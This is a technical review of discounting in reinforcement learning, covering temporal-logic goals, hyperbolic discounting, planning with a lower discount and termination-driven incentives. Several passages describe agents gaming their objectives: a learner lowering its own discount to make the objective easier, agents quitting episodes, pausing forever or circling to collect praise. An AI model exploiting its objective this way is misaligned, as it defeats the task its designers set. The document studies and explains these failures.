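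Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct values are the only solution if the designer also requires a value of 0 in every region that has no good states and that the policy can't leave. When the values are stored in a table, starting every estimate at 0 meets this requirement for a fixed policy, because updates in such a region only copy zeros. This is harder with a neural network, because training on other states can change the estimates in these regions. The agent also doesn't know in advance which regions these are.

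Bozkurt and colleagues instead use a discount slightly below 1 outside good states. The second equation becomes v = γv, and its only solution is 0. The cost is that time between visits matters again. If the agent is certain to keep visiting good states, with k other steps between visits, the value at a good state is

v = (1−g)/(1 − gγᵏ).

The experiments used g = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, certain success is worth 0.99 when k = 10, 0.91 when k = 100 and 0.50 when k = 1,000. An agent would therefore choose a 60% chance of success with a visit to a good state on every step over certain success with 1,000 steps between visits.

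To avoid this, Bozkurt and colleagues require 1−γ to shrink faster than 1−g as both discounts approach 1, which makes the values converge to the probabilities of success. In any finite environment, the optimal policy also maximizes the probability of success once γ is above some threshold. As with Blackwell optimality, no single choice of discounts is close enough to 1 for every environment.

In one experiment, a robot had to reach a safe cell without entering an unsafe one, and each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways. The shortest route from one corner had a 20% chance of taking the robot through an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a different route that reached a safe cell with probability 1 and never entered an unsafe one.

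### How much experience such goals require

An agent can need unlimited experience to learn one of these goals. Suppose the goal is to stay in a good state forever, and on each step one action keeps the agent there with probability 1 and another with probability 0.999999. Always choosing the first action is certain to succeed, while always choosing the second eventually fails with probability 1. Littman and colleagues point out that no fixed number of trials is enough to tell a probability of 1 from one slightly below it.

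Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) generalize this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In their simplest example, the agent's task is to eventually reach a goal. On each step, one action has probability p of leading to the goal, another has probability p of leading to a trap, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Always choosing the right action succeeds with probability 1, but the agent doesn't know which action is which and can only guess until it has reached the goal or the trap.

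To be wrong with probability at most δ in both versions of the environment, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. If the designer doesn't know p, no finite number is always enough.

Yang and colleagues use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires an algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states and actions and in the required precision and confidence. They prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable in all environments if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run meets it. "Stay in a good state for two steps" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" don't. The result holds even if the agent can sample any transition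 from a simulator.

They also tested earlier algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, while lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90% of runs rose steeply as p fell.

Discounting can make a goal learnable by reducing the importance of rare events. If the agent in this example gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 0.99999, the right action is worth 0.99 when p = 0.001 but only 0.09 when p = 0.000001. Choosing the wrong action in the second case loses only 0.09 in value, although it reduces the chance of eventually reaching the goal from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues conjecture that approximations to LTL with fixed discounts are PAC-learnable. The example suggests that PAC-learnability also requires a discount below 1 between visits, because with a discount of 1 there, the right action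 is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, however small p is.

Designers can also avoid the result by setting a deadline, giving the algorithm the smallest transition probability in the environment, or accepting an algorithm that reports how good its policy is without guaranteeing any particular level.

Littman and colleagues suggest random deadlines. In their logic, GLTL (geometric linear temporal logic), each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring on every step. "Always" then means "until a random deadline". If an operator continues with probability μ and the agent leaves the good state with probability ε per step, they give the probability of success as

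(1−μ)/(1−μ+ε).

At μ = 0.9, this falls from 1 to about 0.99 when ε rises from 0 to 0.001, whereas under ordinary LTL it falls from 1 to 0. Small errors in the estimated probabilities therefore matter much less. The task has also changed, because the agent now has to stay in the good state for only about ten steps on average. This is acceptable for a robot balancing a pole in a demonstration, but not for one that could injure someone if it fails once.

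### Adding rewards with different discounts

A designer may also want to combine rewards that are discounted at different rates. If the rewards share a discount, their weighted sum is another Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce no other combination of them. When the discounts differ, a single Markov reward sometimes cannot reproduce even their plain sum.

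Suppose that on each step a hospital robot can either tidy the ward or maintain its motors. Tidying gives the nurses a reward of 3, and their discount factor is 0.5 because they care mainly about the current shift. Maintenance gives the engineers a reward of 1, and their discount factor is 0.9. Alice wants to maximise the sum of the nurses' and engineers' returns.

| Step | Tidying adds | Maintenance adds |
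|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.73 |

The robot should tidy twice and then do maintenance forever, for a total of 12.6. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because the state never changes. Always doing maintenance gives 10, always tidying gives 6, and choosing at random gives something in between.

With a single Markov reward and a constant discount, by contrast, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A transition-dependent discount doesn't solve Alice's problem either, because it multiplies all later rewards by the same number, and the engineers' reward has to be discounted less than the nurses'.

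Replanning makes the result worse. If the robot recalculates the best plan on every step and treats the current step as step 0, tidying always looks better, by 3 to 1. This violates dynamic consistency because the robot plans to start maintenance two steps later but never does. It ends up with 6, less than half of what the best plan gives.

Alice can solve the problem by including the elapsed time in the state. She could instead record the current weight of a unit of the engineers' reward relative to a unit of the nurses'. This ratio is 1.8 after one step and 3.24 after two, and it keeps growing, so the robot needs infinitely many states unless it can stop updating it. In this example it can stop after two steps, because maintenance stays better from then on.

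In any finite environment, the rewards with the highest discount factor eventually outweigh the others, which then only break ties. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1994 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz as a study of optimal policies with two discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* states its general conclusion in its title.

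The same difficulty arises in temporal logic when its operators have discounts. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives all operators the same discount, because a policy may need infinite memory if the discounts differ.

### Hyperbolic discounting

If the nurses and the engineers both valued the same task at 1, its combined weight would be 0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ, or 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.85 on the first four steps. Each weight is a larger fraction of the one before, at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81, and the fraction approaches 0.9. Hyperbolic discounting has the same pattern. It gives a reward t steps away the weight

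1/(1 + kt),

where k is a positive number that sets how quickly the weight falls at first.

Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount this way, though they note that researchers dispute how accurate the model is. The best-known consequence of this discounting is the preference reversal described earlier, in which someone plans to wait one more day for $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

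Uncertainty about danger can also produce this formula. Suppose that something may end the task before the agent collects its reward. If the risk per unit of time is a known constant λ, the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent doesn't know λ, it has to average over the possible values. Fedus and colleagues follow Sozou (1998), who shows that an exponential distribution with mean k gives

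∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards. Other distributions give other discount functions. Fedus and colleagues also mention an explanation by Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in which uncertainty about when rewards arrive, rather than about survival, leads to hyperbolic discounting.

The weight falls more slowly over time because survival is evidence that the risk is low. At k = 0.1, the chance of surviving the first step is 1/1.1, or 0.91. After 90 steps without an accident, the chance of surviving the next one is 10/10.1, or 0.99.

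This explains why someone might take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow and, at the same time, choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365 days, an example from Fedus and colleagues. It doesn't explain why the person would change their mind on day 365. By then, they have survived a year and should think the risk is lower than they first did. With k = 1, the chance of surviving one more day is 366/367, so waiting is worth about $1.097 million. The reversal happens only if the person ignores this evidence and uses the original weights again.

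Whether hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent depends on whether delays are measured from each new decision or from the start of the task. Fedus and colleagues credit Strotz (1955) with showing that only exponential discounting is consistent when delays are measured from each decision. If they are measured from the start of the task, any discount function gives consistent plans, but the best action can depend on the elapsed time.

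Suppose k = 0.2 and the robot can take either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. At the start, waiting is worth 2/3, so it should take the immediate reward. If it gets the same offer after surviving 50 steps, waiting is worth 2 × 11/13, or 1.69, so it should wait. A policy that ignores elapsed time would make the same choice both times.

Fedus and colleagues build a learning algorithm on the fact that hyperbolic weights are averages of exponential ones. For k = 1, the weight 1/(1+t) is the plain average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1. Their agent uses one neural network to learn values for several discounts at once, then combines these values into an approximate hyperbolic value. The method also works for other discount functions that are averages of exponential ones.

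The averaging is exact only if all the values are for the same policy. Ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.9 may learn values for policies that differ after the next action, in which case the average does not describe any single policy. If an agent uses hyperbolic values and measures delay from the current step at every decision, it may also abandon a plan that it was right to make.

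## The discount as part of the task and as a setting of the learner

So far, γ has mostly described what a designer wants, but it also appears inside learning algorithms, where it sets how strongly the value estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next. The two numbers can differ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, call the discount in the problem the evaluation discount and the discount in the algorithm the guidance discount. The agent computes its policy with the guidance discount. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's policy, both measured in the real environment with the evaluation discount.

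If the agent knows the environment exactly, a lower guidance discount can save computing time but can't improve the policy. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later, a robot that plans at 0.9 takes the reward of 1, even if Alice's own discount is 0.99 and she would rather wait.

### Training at one discount and scoring at another

Published test scores often mix the two roles. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 500 on CartPole, a standard task that gives a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps. Its agent never uses a discount above 0.999, and at 0.999 those 500 rewards add up to only 394. The score must therefore be an undiscounted total, although the agent trained with a discount.

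They also trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, at several constant discounts. These are the average scores over five random seeds, for a two-legged robot (Humanoid) and a four-legged one (Ant):

| γ in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 724 | 1,223 |
| 0.95 | 3,280 | 3,237 |
| 0.97 | 6,185 | 3,602 |
| 0.98 | 6,346 | 3,761 |
| 0.99 | 5,371 | 3,101 |
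| 0.999 | 5,576 | 918 |

The best scores in the table come at a discount of 0.98, where the horizon is 50 steps, even though episodes could last 1,000 steps and the score counts every step equally. A perfect learner should do about as well at 0.999 as at any lower value. The lower discount helps SAC to learn, but the task is still to walk well for the whole episode. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat γ as part of the problem when the objective is discounted, and as a choice about estimation when it isn't.

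### Why a lower discount can give a better policy

A lower discount can protect an agent from errors in its model of the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 1 now or go through a door. With probability 0.05 the door leads to a room that pays 0.1 per step forever, starting on the next step, and otherwise it leads nowhere. At Alice's discount of 0.99, the room is worth 9.9 and the door about 0.5, so the robot should take the 1. But the robot has tried the door only once and found the room, so in its model the door always leads there. It therefore goes through the door if it plans with a discount of 0.99, but with a discount of 0.9 it values the door at 0.9 and takes the 1.

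The lower discount gave the right answer by luck. If the door led to the room half the time, going through it would be worth 4.95 and the robot should do so, but a robot planning with γ = 0.9 would still take the reward of 1. Lowering γ trades one kind of mistake for another, which is worthwhile when the model is poor.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. They fix the reward and consider the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set, and when γ is close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of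 the 1,024 deterministic policies. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

The proof that the set never loses a policy works by slowing the environment down. For example, if the agent in any environment with γ = 0.5 is made to stay where it is with probability 8/9 on each step, and γ is raised to 0.9, every policy has five times its old value, so the same policy is optimal. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that every γ strictly between 0 and 1 allows the same sets of best policies, because there the designer could change the reward, while here the reward stays fixed.

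They also bound the planning loss. If the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and r_max, and has n samples of each state–action pair, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss is at most

[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] · r_max + 2r_max/(1−γ)² · √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)),

where |Π| is the number of policies just described. The first term is the cost of planning with the wrong discount, and it falls to 0 as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the cost of the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

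The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose for choosing γ. With ten states, two actions, r_max = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the loss can never exceed 100. Even with a million samples of every state-action pair, the bound is about 50 at the best γ.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each environment, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 short runs). The best guidance discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99.

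To choose the guidance discount γ from the data alone, they used cross-validation, computing policies from two thirds of the data and testing them in a model built from the remaining third. This did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each amount of data. They tested every policy with a discount of 0.99, whatever γ it was computed with, because values computed at different discounts wouldn't have been comparable.

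### What a lower discount assumes about the environment

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the practice discount regularization. Regularization is the general name for methods that limit overfitting. The paper shows that, for some learning algorithms, discount regularization is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the value estimates. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues say it is common in mobile health, medicine and education, especially where data are scarce, and argue that it has side effects its users may not intend.

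Their main theorem gives another way to get the same policy. Keep the original γ, but plan as if on each step, with probability ε, the next state comes from one fixed distribution that is the same for every state and action. This has the same optimal policy as planning at γ(1−ε). The random jump has the same expected value wherever the agent is and whatever it does, so it only adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless in a continuing task. (If the task has an absorbing state, the jump must apply there too, or the constant would reward longer episodes.)

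Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to ε = 1/11, so the agent plans as if about one in eleven of its actions had no effect on the next state. Rathnam and colleagues find two faults with this assumption.

One problem is that ε stays the same however much data the agent has about an action. Mixing in the fixed distribution is like adding made-up observations to the real ones. At γ = 0.9, the agent adds one for every ten real observations, so an action tried 10 times gets 1 and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100. A sensible method would give the data more weight as they accumulate. For example, if it added 10 made-up observations in both cases, they would be half the total for the first action and about 1% for the second.

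The other fault is that the fixed distribution is the same for every action. In River Swim, a standard test with six states in a row, one action moves the agent left and the other can move it right against a current. Mixing the same distribution into both makes them look more alike than they are. When Rathnam and colleagues instead mixed a leftward move into one action and a rightward move into the other, the agent lost less value.

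They compared discount regularization with adding a fixed number of made-up observations, spread evenly over the next states, using 5,000 data sets in each of three small environments. Adding observations did better in River Swim and in the random environments of Jiang and colleagues. The two methods performed about equally well in a grid, and also in a separate simulator of cancer treatment. Discount regularization works, but simple alternatives can match or beat it without changing γ.

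Their own method chooses ε separately for each state–action pair, to minimise the expected squared error in the estimated transition probabilities:

ε = K/(K + number of observations),

where K depends on how random the transition is. If an action leads to either of two states out of six with equal probability, K is 1.5, so ε is 0.33 after 3 observations and 0.05 after 30. The true probabilities are unknown, so the agent has to estimate K from the same data. Even so, the loss was close to the lowest that any single ε achieved, with no tuning. A version that adjusted value estimates instead of transition probabilities did worse.

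Using a separate ε for each pair is not equivalent to using a separate discount for each pair, because the jump then adds different constants to different rewards, and dropping those constants can change which policy is best.

### Discounts that the learner adapts

Other researchers let the learner vary its horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) plans fewer steps ahead from states where the learned model has been less accurate. Wang and colleagues' method, AdaGamma, trains a small neural network that outputs a discount γ(s) for each state, usually between 0.9 and 0.999. The learning algorithm uses the target r + γ(s)V(s′), where V is its current value estimate.

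This network is difficult to train because the agent can shrink the usual prediction error, the difference between r + γ(s)V(s′) and V(s), by dropping whatever is hard to predict. If the rewards are predictable but the next states are not, setting γ(s) = 0 makes the target just r, which the agent can predict perfectly, so the error is 0.

Wang and colleagues observed this collapse in a task where a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. When trained on the prediction error alone, the network output the lowest discount allowed, 0.9, in every state they checked. With added penalties on extreme values, it output about 0.911 in almost every state. The robot's score fell only slightly, from about 27.2 to 26.4, so a designer who watched only the score might have missed the problem.

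AdaGamma instead compares the one-step target with a return G over several steps, usually five, computed with a separate reference discount. The network minimises

(r + γ(s)V(s′) − G)².

Suppose the reward is always 1 and the reference discount is 0.99, so that G is 100. The best γ(s) is 0.99 if V(s′) is correct at 100, but 99/105, or about 0.943, if V(s′) is too high at 105. The lower discount cancels the error in the estimate and doesn't reflect how much anyone values later rewards. In the collapse test, discounts trained this way varied about fifteen times as much between states as those trained on the prediction error with the same penalties.

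With SAC, AdaGamma scored higher than the usual constant of 0.99, but part of the gain comes from 0.99 being a poor choice for these tasks:

| Task | Constant 0.99 | Best constant tried | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 |
| Goals and hazards, reward | 27.8 | 28.0 (γ = 0.98) | 28.3 |
| Goals and hazards, safety cost | 52.5 | 46.5 (γ = 0.98) | 29.4 |

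On Humanoid the improvement shrinks from 29% to 9%, and on Ant from 33% to 9%. The Humanoid result still looks reliable, because the five seeds varied little. On Ant, AdaGamma beats the best constant by 351, while the standard deviation between seeds is 1,155 for AdaGamma and 645 for the constant.

The learned discounts also depend on the algorithm. On Ant they averaged 0.973 with SAC and 0.999 with PPO, which correspond to horizons of about 37 and 1,000 steps. If the network had learned how far ahead the task requires an agent to look, the two averages should be similar. They were similar on the other tasks reported, so Ant may be an exception, but it is enough to show that one can't infer the task's discount from the learner's.

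### What keeps the task fixed

An agent that chooses its own discount factor can make its objective easier instead of getting better at meeting it. If the reward is −1 on every step forever, lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.9 raises the agent's value from −1,000 to −10, even though it behaves the same way. Raising γ likewise increases the value if the reward is +1 on every step.

AdaGamma's training prevents the simplest version of this, but it doesn't determine the discount by itself. In the example where every reward is 1, suppose the reference discount is 0.9 and the value estimates are correct for 0.9. Then V and G are both 10, and γ(s) = 0.9 makes the error 0. If the reference and γ(s) are both 0.99, V and G are both 100 and the error is again 0. The learned discount therefore depends on how the reference is set. In the main SAC runs, the reference moved a tenth of the way towards the average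 learned discount every five episodes. Wang and colleagues turned off this update for the collapse test, so the test can't rule out that the reference and the learned discount would slowly drift together. The limits on γ(s) and a small penalty for moving away from a target value restrain such a drift.

The stronger safeguard is outside the learner. The environment decides when an episode ends, and AdaGamma's network can't override it. The final score doesn't use the learned discount. The same was true of a four-week trial at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, where the agent chose which coupons to offer. Wang and colleagues randomly divided about a million users between AdaGamma and ordinary SAC and counted the extra orders the recommendations produced. AdaGamma produced more throughout the trial, with almost equal spending on coupons. This is good evidence that the whole system worked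 better on a measure it couldn't alter, but weaker evidence for state-dependent discounts in particular, because Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a well-tuned constant discount in the trial.

Keeping the two roles apart matters most when the task has variable discounts of its own. In the nurse example, Alice used a discount of 0.1 after asking the nurse and 0.9 otherwise. These discounts ranked giving the right dose without checking highest, followed by checking and then giving the right dose. If a learner replaces both discounts with 0.9, checking and giving the right dose is worth 12 and skipping the check only 9, so their order reverses. Alice could instead let the learner multiply her discounts by a factor of its own. A factor of 0.95 preserves her whole ranking, and a discount of 0 still ends the episode. A factor that is too low could still reorder policies, so she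 should evaluate the learned policy with her original discounts.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

When a designer learns the reward from people's judgements, those judgements may contain no information about the discount γ. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under that assumption, if each clip is a single step, its total is just the immediate reward, which does not depend on γ.

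Suppose the corridor has a reward of 0.5 at the top exit, 1 at the bottom exit and 0 elsewhere. People who compare single steps would prefer the bottom exit to the top one, and either exit to an ordinary move. From enough noisy judgements, a designer could recover these rewards up to a constant. But the best exit also depends on whether γ is above about 0.71, and single-step judgements contain no information about γ. Comparing three-step clips would help if people discount rewards within a clip. Their choice between walking down and out, and leaving by the top and then doing nothing for two steps, would show whether their γ is above or below that threshold.

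Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known use of this method, fine-tuning language models, treats each judged response as a clip of one step. If a designer later uses such a reward over a sequence of steps, the judgements give no basis for choosing γ. Changing the termination rule causes a similar problem. As the corridor with the pit showed, adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but can make an agent seek or avoid the end when their lengths differ. A reward fitted under one termination rule therefore needs to be checked again under another.

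One proposal is that people judge clips by regret, meaning how much the actions fall short of the best available ones. A car that speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet has lost no reward so far, while one that escapes a crash with a scrape has lost a little. The first clip is therefore better by total reward but worse by regret. In a delivery game played on a grid, regret predicted the choices of people recruited online better than total reward did.

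Regret depends on the discount even for a single step, because it compares an action with the best future. In the corridor, moving down from cell 1 has no regret at γ = 0.9 but a regret of 0.25 at γ = 0.5. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of clips by regret, any reward and discount that fit the data have the same optimal policies as the true ones. This is because a clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal.

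This result identifies neither the discount nor the rest of the ranking. Suppose the reward in the corridor is −1 for moving up and 0 for moving down. Each move up then has a regret of 1 and each move down a regret of 0 at every γ, so comparisons of single steps are the same at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. But as shown earlier, the four behaviours rank differently under this reward at the two discounts. Anyone who uses the learned reward to rank imperfect policies therefore still has to get γ from another source.

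Watching a perfect agent gives even less information about its discount. Pitis's result implies that, for any constant γ below 1, some reward explains the agent's behaviour. A designer can learn the discount from choices only by determining the rewards separately, for instance with immediate gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting A for certain and a 50% chance of B, with nothing otherwise, B is worth twice as much to them as A. If they would also wait 10 steps for B rather than take A now, but would not wait 20, their γ lies between 0.933 and 0.966. This assumes that they discount at a constant rate and that their choices between gambles follow expected utility.

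### Tuning the reward to suit the learner

Designers who write rewards by hand can confuse the task's discount with the learner's without noticing. Suppose Alice values a delivery at 2 and discounts at 0.99 per step, but her algorithm trains with a discount of 0.9. The robot keeps taking an immediate reward of 1 instead of making the delivery ten steps later. She raises the delivery reward to 3, which is worth 1.05 at γ = 0.9, and the robot now makes the delivery.

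The reward of 3 no longer measures what a delivery is worth to Alice, because it includes a correction for the learner's discount and this particular delay. If a colleague reuses the reward with a better algorithm that can train at γ = 0.99, the robot will accept an immediate penalty of up to 2.71 for a delivery that Alice values at 1.81. Even at γ = 0.9, the correction is too small for a delivery twenty steps away, which is worth 0.36 to the robot and 1.64 to Alice. She could instead have left the reward at 2, tried several guidance discounts, and compared the resulting policies at γ = 0.99.

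## Unintended incentives from the way episodes end

The learning algorithm counts all reward after the end of an episode as 0. If a robot's expected return from continuing is negative, it does better by ending the episode, even by falling over. Finishing the task lowers its return if the expected return from continuing is positive. Researchers have found agents that quit early and agents that avoid finishing, often when the designer had thought about the rewards but not about how the episode ends.

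### Quitting, stalling and lunging

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a study of how the choice of objective affects the search for a good policy, includes an example in which an agent should balance a simulated pendulum upright. The agent receives penalties as it goes, and the episode ends early if the pendulum leaves a permitted region. This creates a false solution, in which the agent drives the pendulum out of the region to avoid further penalties. The false solution is a local optimum, so a learner that starts near it can get stuck there even though balancing is better. The usual fix is an "alive bonus", a constant added to the reward at every step to make the rewards non-negative. Many benchmark tasks include one, but the paper argues that earlier work hadn't emphasised the danger enough.

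An agent can also avoid losing by keeping the episode from ending. Suppose a program that plays Tetris gets a reward of 1 for each completed line and −1 for losing, and can pause the game. It should play as long as it can expect to complete more lines. Just before an unavoidable loss, playing on is worth −1 and pausing forever is worth 0, so it should pause and never resume. Alice could give it a reward of −0.02 for each paused step, which at γ = 0.99 makes pausing forever worth −2, or she could remove the pause button.

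*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) provides the clearest recent case. An expert watches a robot and triggers an emergency stop when it is about to go wrong. The robot starts with an existing policy, and further training should reduce the number of stops without losing what that policy can already do. When the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, with no reward or penalty for it, the robot still learned to avoid interventions, but it abandoned the original policy and its success rate collapsed. Because the stops carried no reward or penalty, the only plausible cause is the termination rule. Ending the episode removed all later value, which outweighed everything else in the objective. Treating the stop as a truncation fixes this, because the algorithm then still uses the value of the next state.

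*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-legged robot, trained in simulation, that has six seconds to reach a target. Its main reward depends on its distance from the target at the end of the episode, and it receives small penalties for effort and rough movements along the way. If the reward covers too short a period at the end, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulated episode ends before it lands, but a real robot would crash. Rudin and colleagues therefore spread the reward over the last second, so that the robot has to stop at the target and stay upright.

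Rudin and colleagues found that their robot stood still for most of the episode and then ran to the target. The final reward comes at a fixed time, so waiting doesn't delay it, but waiting does postpone the penalties for walking, which discounting then reduces. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps later counts 37% as much. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. They wanted the robot to save energy over the whole episode and had no reason to prefer that it use energy late, so the new penalty corrects for the discount.

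Language-model agents often have to end their own episodes. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) train a small model to control a robot arm by writing code, with at most 60 requests per episode. The task succeeds if the objects end up in the right place, but strict success also requires the model to call finish(). The episode also ends if the model stops writing code or runs out of requests. The training method may give the model little reason to call finish(), because it credits each request by how much that request changes the predicted chance that the objects end up in the right place, and calling finish() doesn't move any objects. This is an inference from how the method assigns credit.

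### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

People who train an agent by hand tend to praise it more than they criticise it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined the feedback of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive than negative reward, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines per game, yet these trainers gave mostly positive reward.

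This becomes a problem if the episode ends at the goal. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for each of the 19 steps on the shortest route, and the agent can also get 0.5 per step by walking round a loop through the start, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. At γ = 0.99, the route has a discounted return of 17.4, while walking round the loop forever has a return of 50. The trainer would have to add about 39 to the reward for the last step to make the goal more attractive. At γ = 0.7, the route's return is 3.3 and the loop's is 1.7, so the problem disappears.

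They first tested this with 19 reward functions fitted to the car trainers' feedback. The car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, and each attempt stopped after 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents were still learning, since with every reward function they collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles.

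The trainers had given this feedback to agents that considered only the next reward, so they could not adapt to a higher γ. In the next experiment, trainers could adapt to the γ their agent used. Participants recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells and find water, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Each participant trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

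Fewer agents reached the goal five times as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at γ = 0.7. Of the 42 fitted reward functions, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who gave mostly negative reward. Trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But avoiding every positive circuit is an unnatural way to teach, and few trainers managed it.

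Knox and Stone then removed the ending, so that reaching the water returned the robot to the start as an ordinary transition and later rewards still counted. In the loop example, repeating the 19-step route now gives a reward of 1 on every step forever and is worth 100, twice as much as the loop. With 107 new trainers, success was about equally common at every γ below 1, and the share of agents that reached the goal five times was highest at γ = 0.99.

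The higher discount also helped agents adapt when their route was blocked, which the success rate doesn't measure. Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route after training and tested the agents that had learned it. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the water. At γ = 0.9 only 1 of 14 did, and none did at lower discounts. An agent that considers only the next reward can learn which moves its trainer likes, but not where those moves lead.

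The episodic and continuing experiments took place at different times with different participants, which weakens the comparison. A later experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning trainers to the two versions at γ = 0.99. It also added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. A trainer could then no longer succeed by punishing everything, since the agent's quickest way to end the punishment was to fall into the pit. Agents in the continuing version again reached the water more reliably (p < 0.0001 for reaching it ten times).

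In the episodic version, a weaker algorithm did better than the stronger one, probably because it was worse at finding the positive circuits. Like many practical methods, it mostly updated the values of nearby states. It gained no clear benefit from the continuing version, because praise raised the values of places it had already visited and kept it near them. Knox and Stone therefore recommend low discount factors for current applications and continuing tasks with high discount factors for research. Making the task continuing removes the incentive to avoid the goal, but a practical learner may still fail to find it.

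### Survival bias in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, a designer supplies demonstrations instead of rewards. A model called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For each state and action, it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is high if the pair looks like the expert's, and the agent gets more reward when D is higher. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D) and log D. Whatever the demonstrations show, the first favours long episodes because it is never negative, and the second favours short ones because it is never positive. Researchers call the first effect survival bias.

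*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent takes the same route but returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. Half the moves in both runs are from state 1 to state 2, so a fully trained discriminator gives that move D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's run and a quarter of the agent's, so it gets D = 2/3. The expert never moves back to state 1, so that move gets D = 0.

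With natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives these three moves rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's run has a discounted return of 1.78 and the run with the detour has 2.44. The detour itself earns no reward, but it lets the agent collect the 0.69 twice. The expert's run has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

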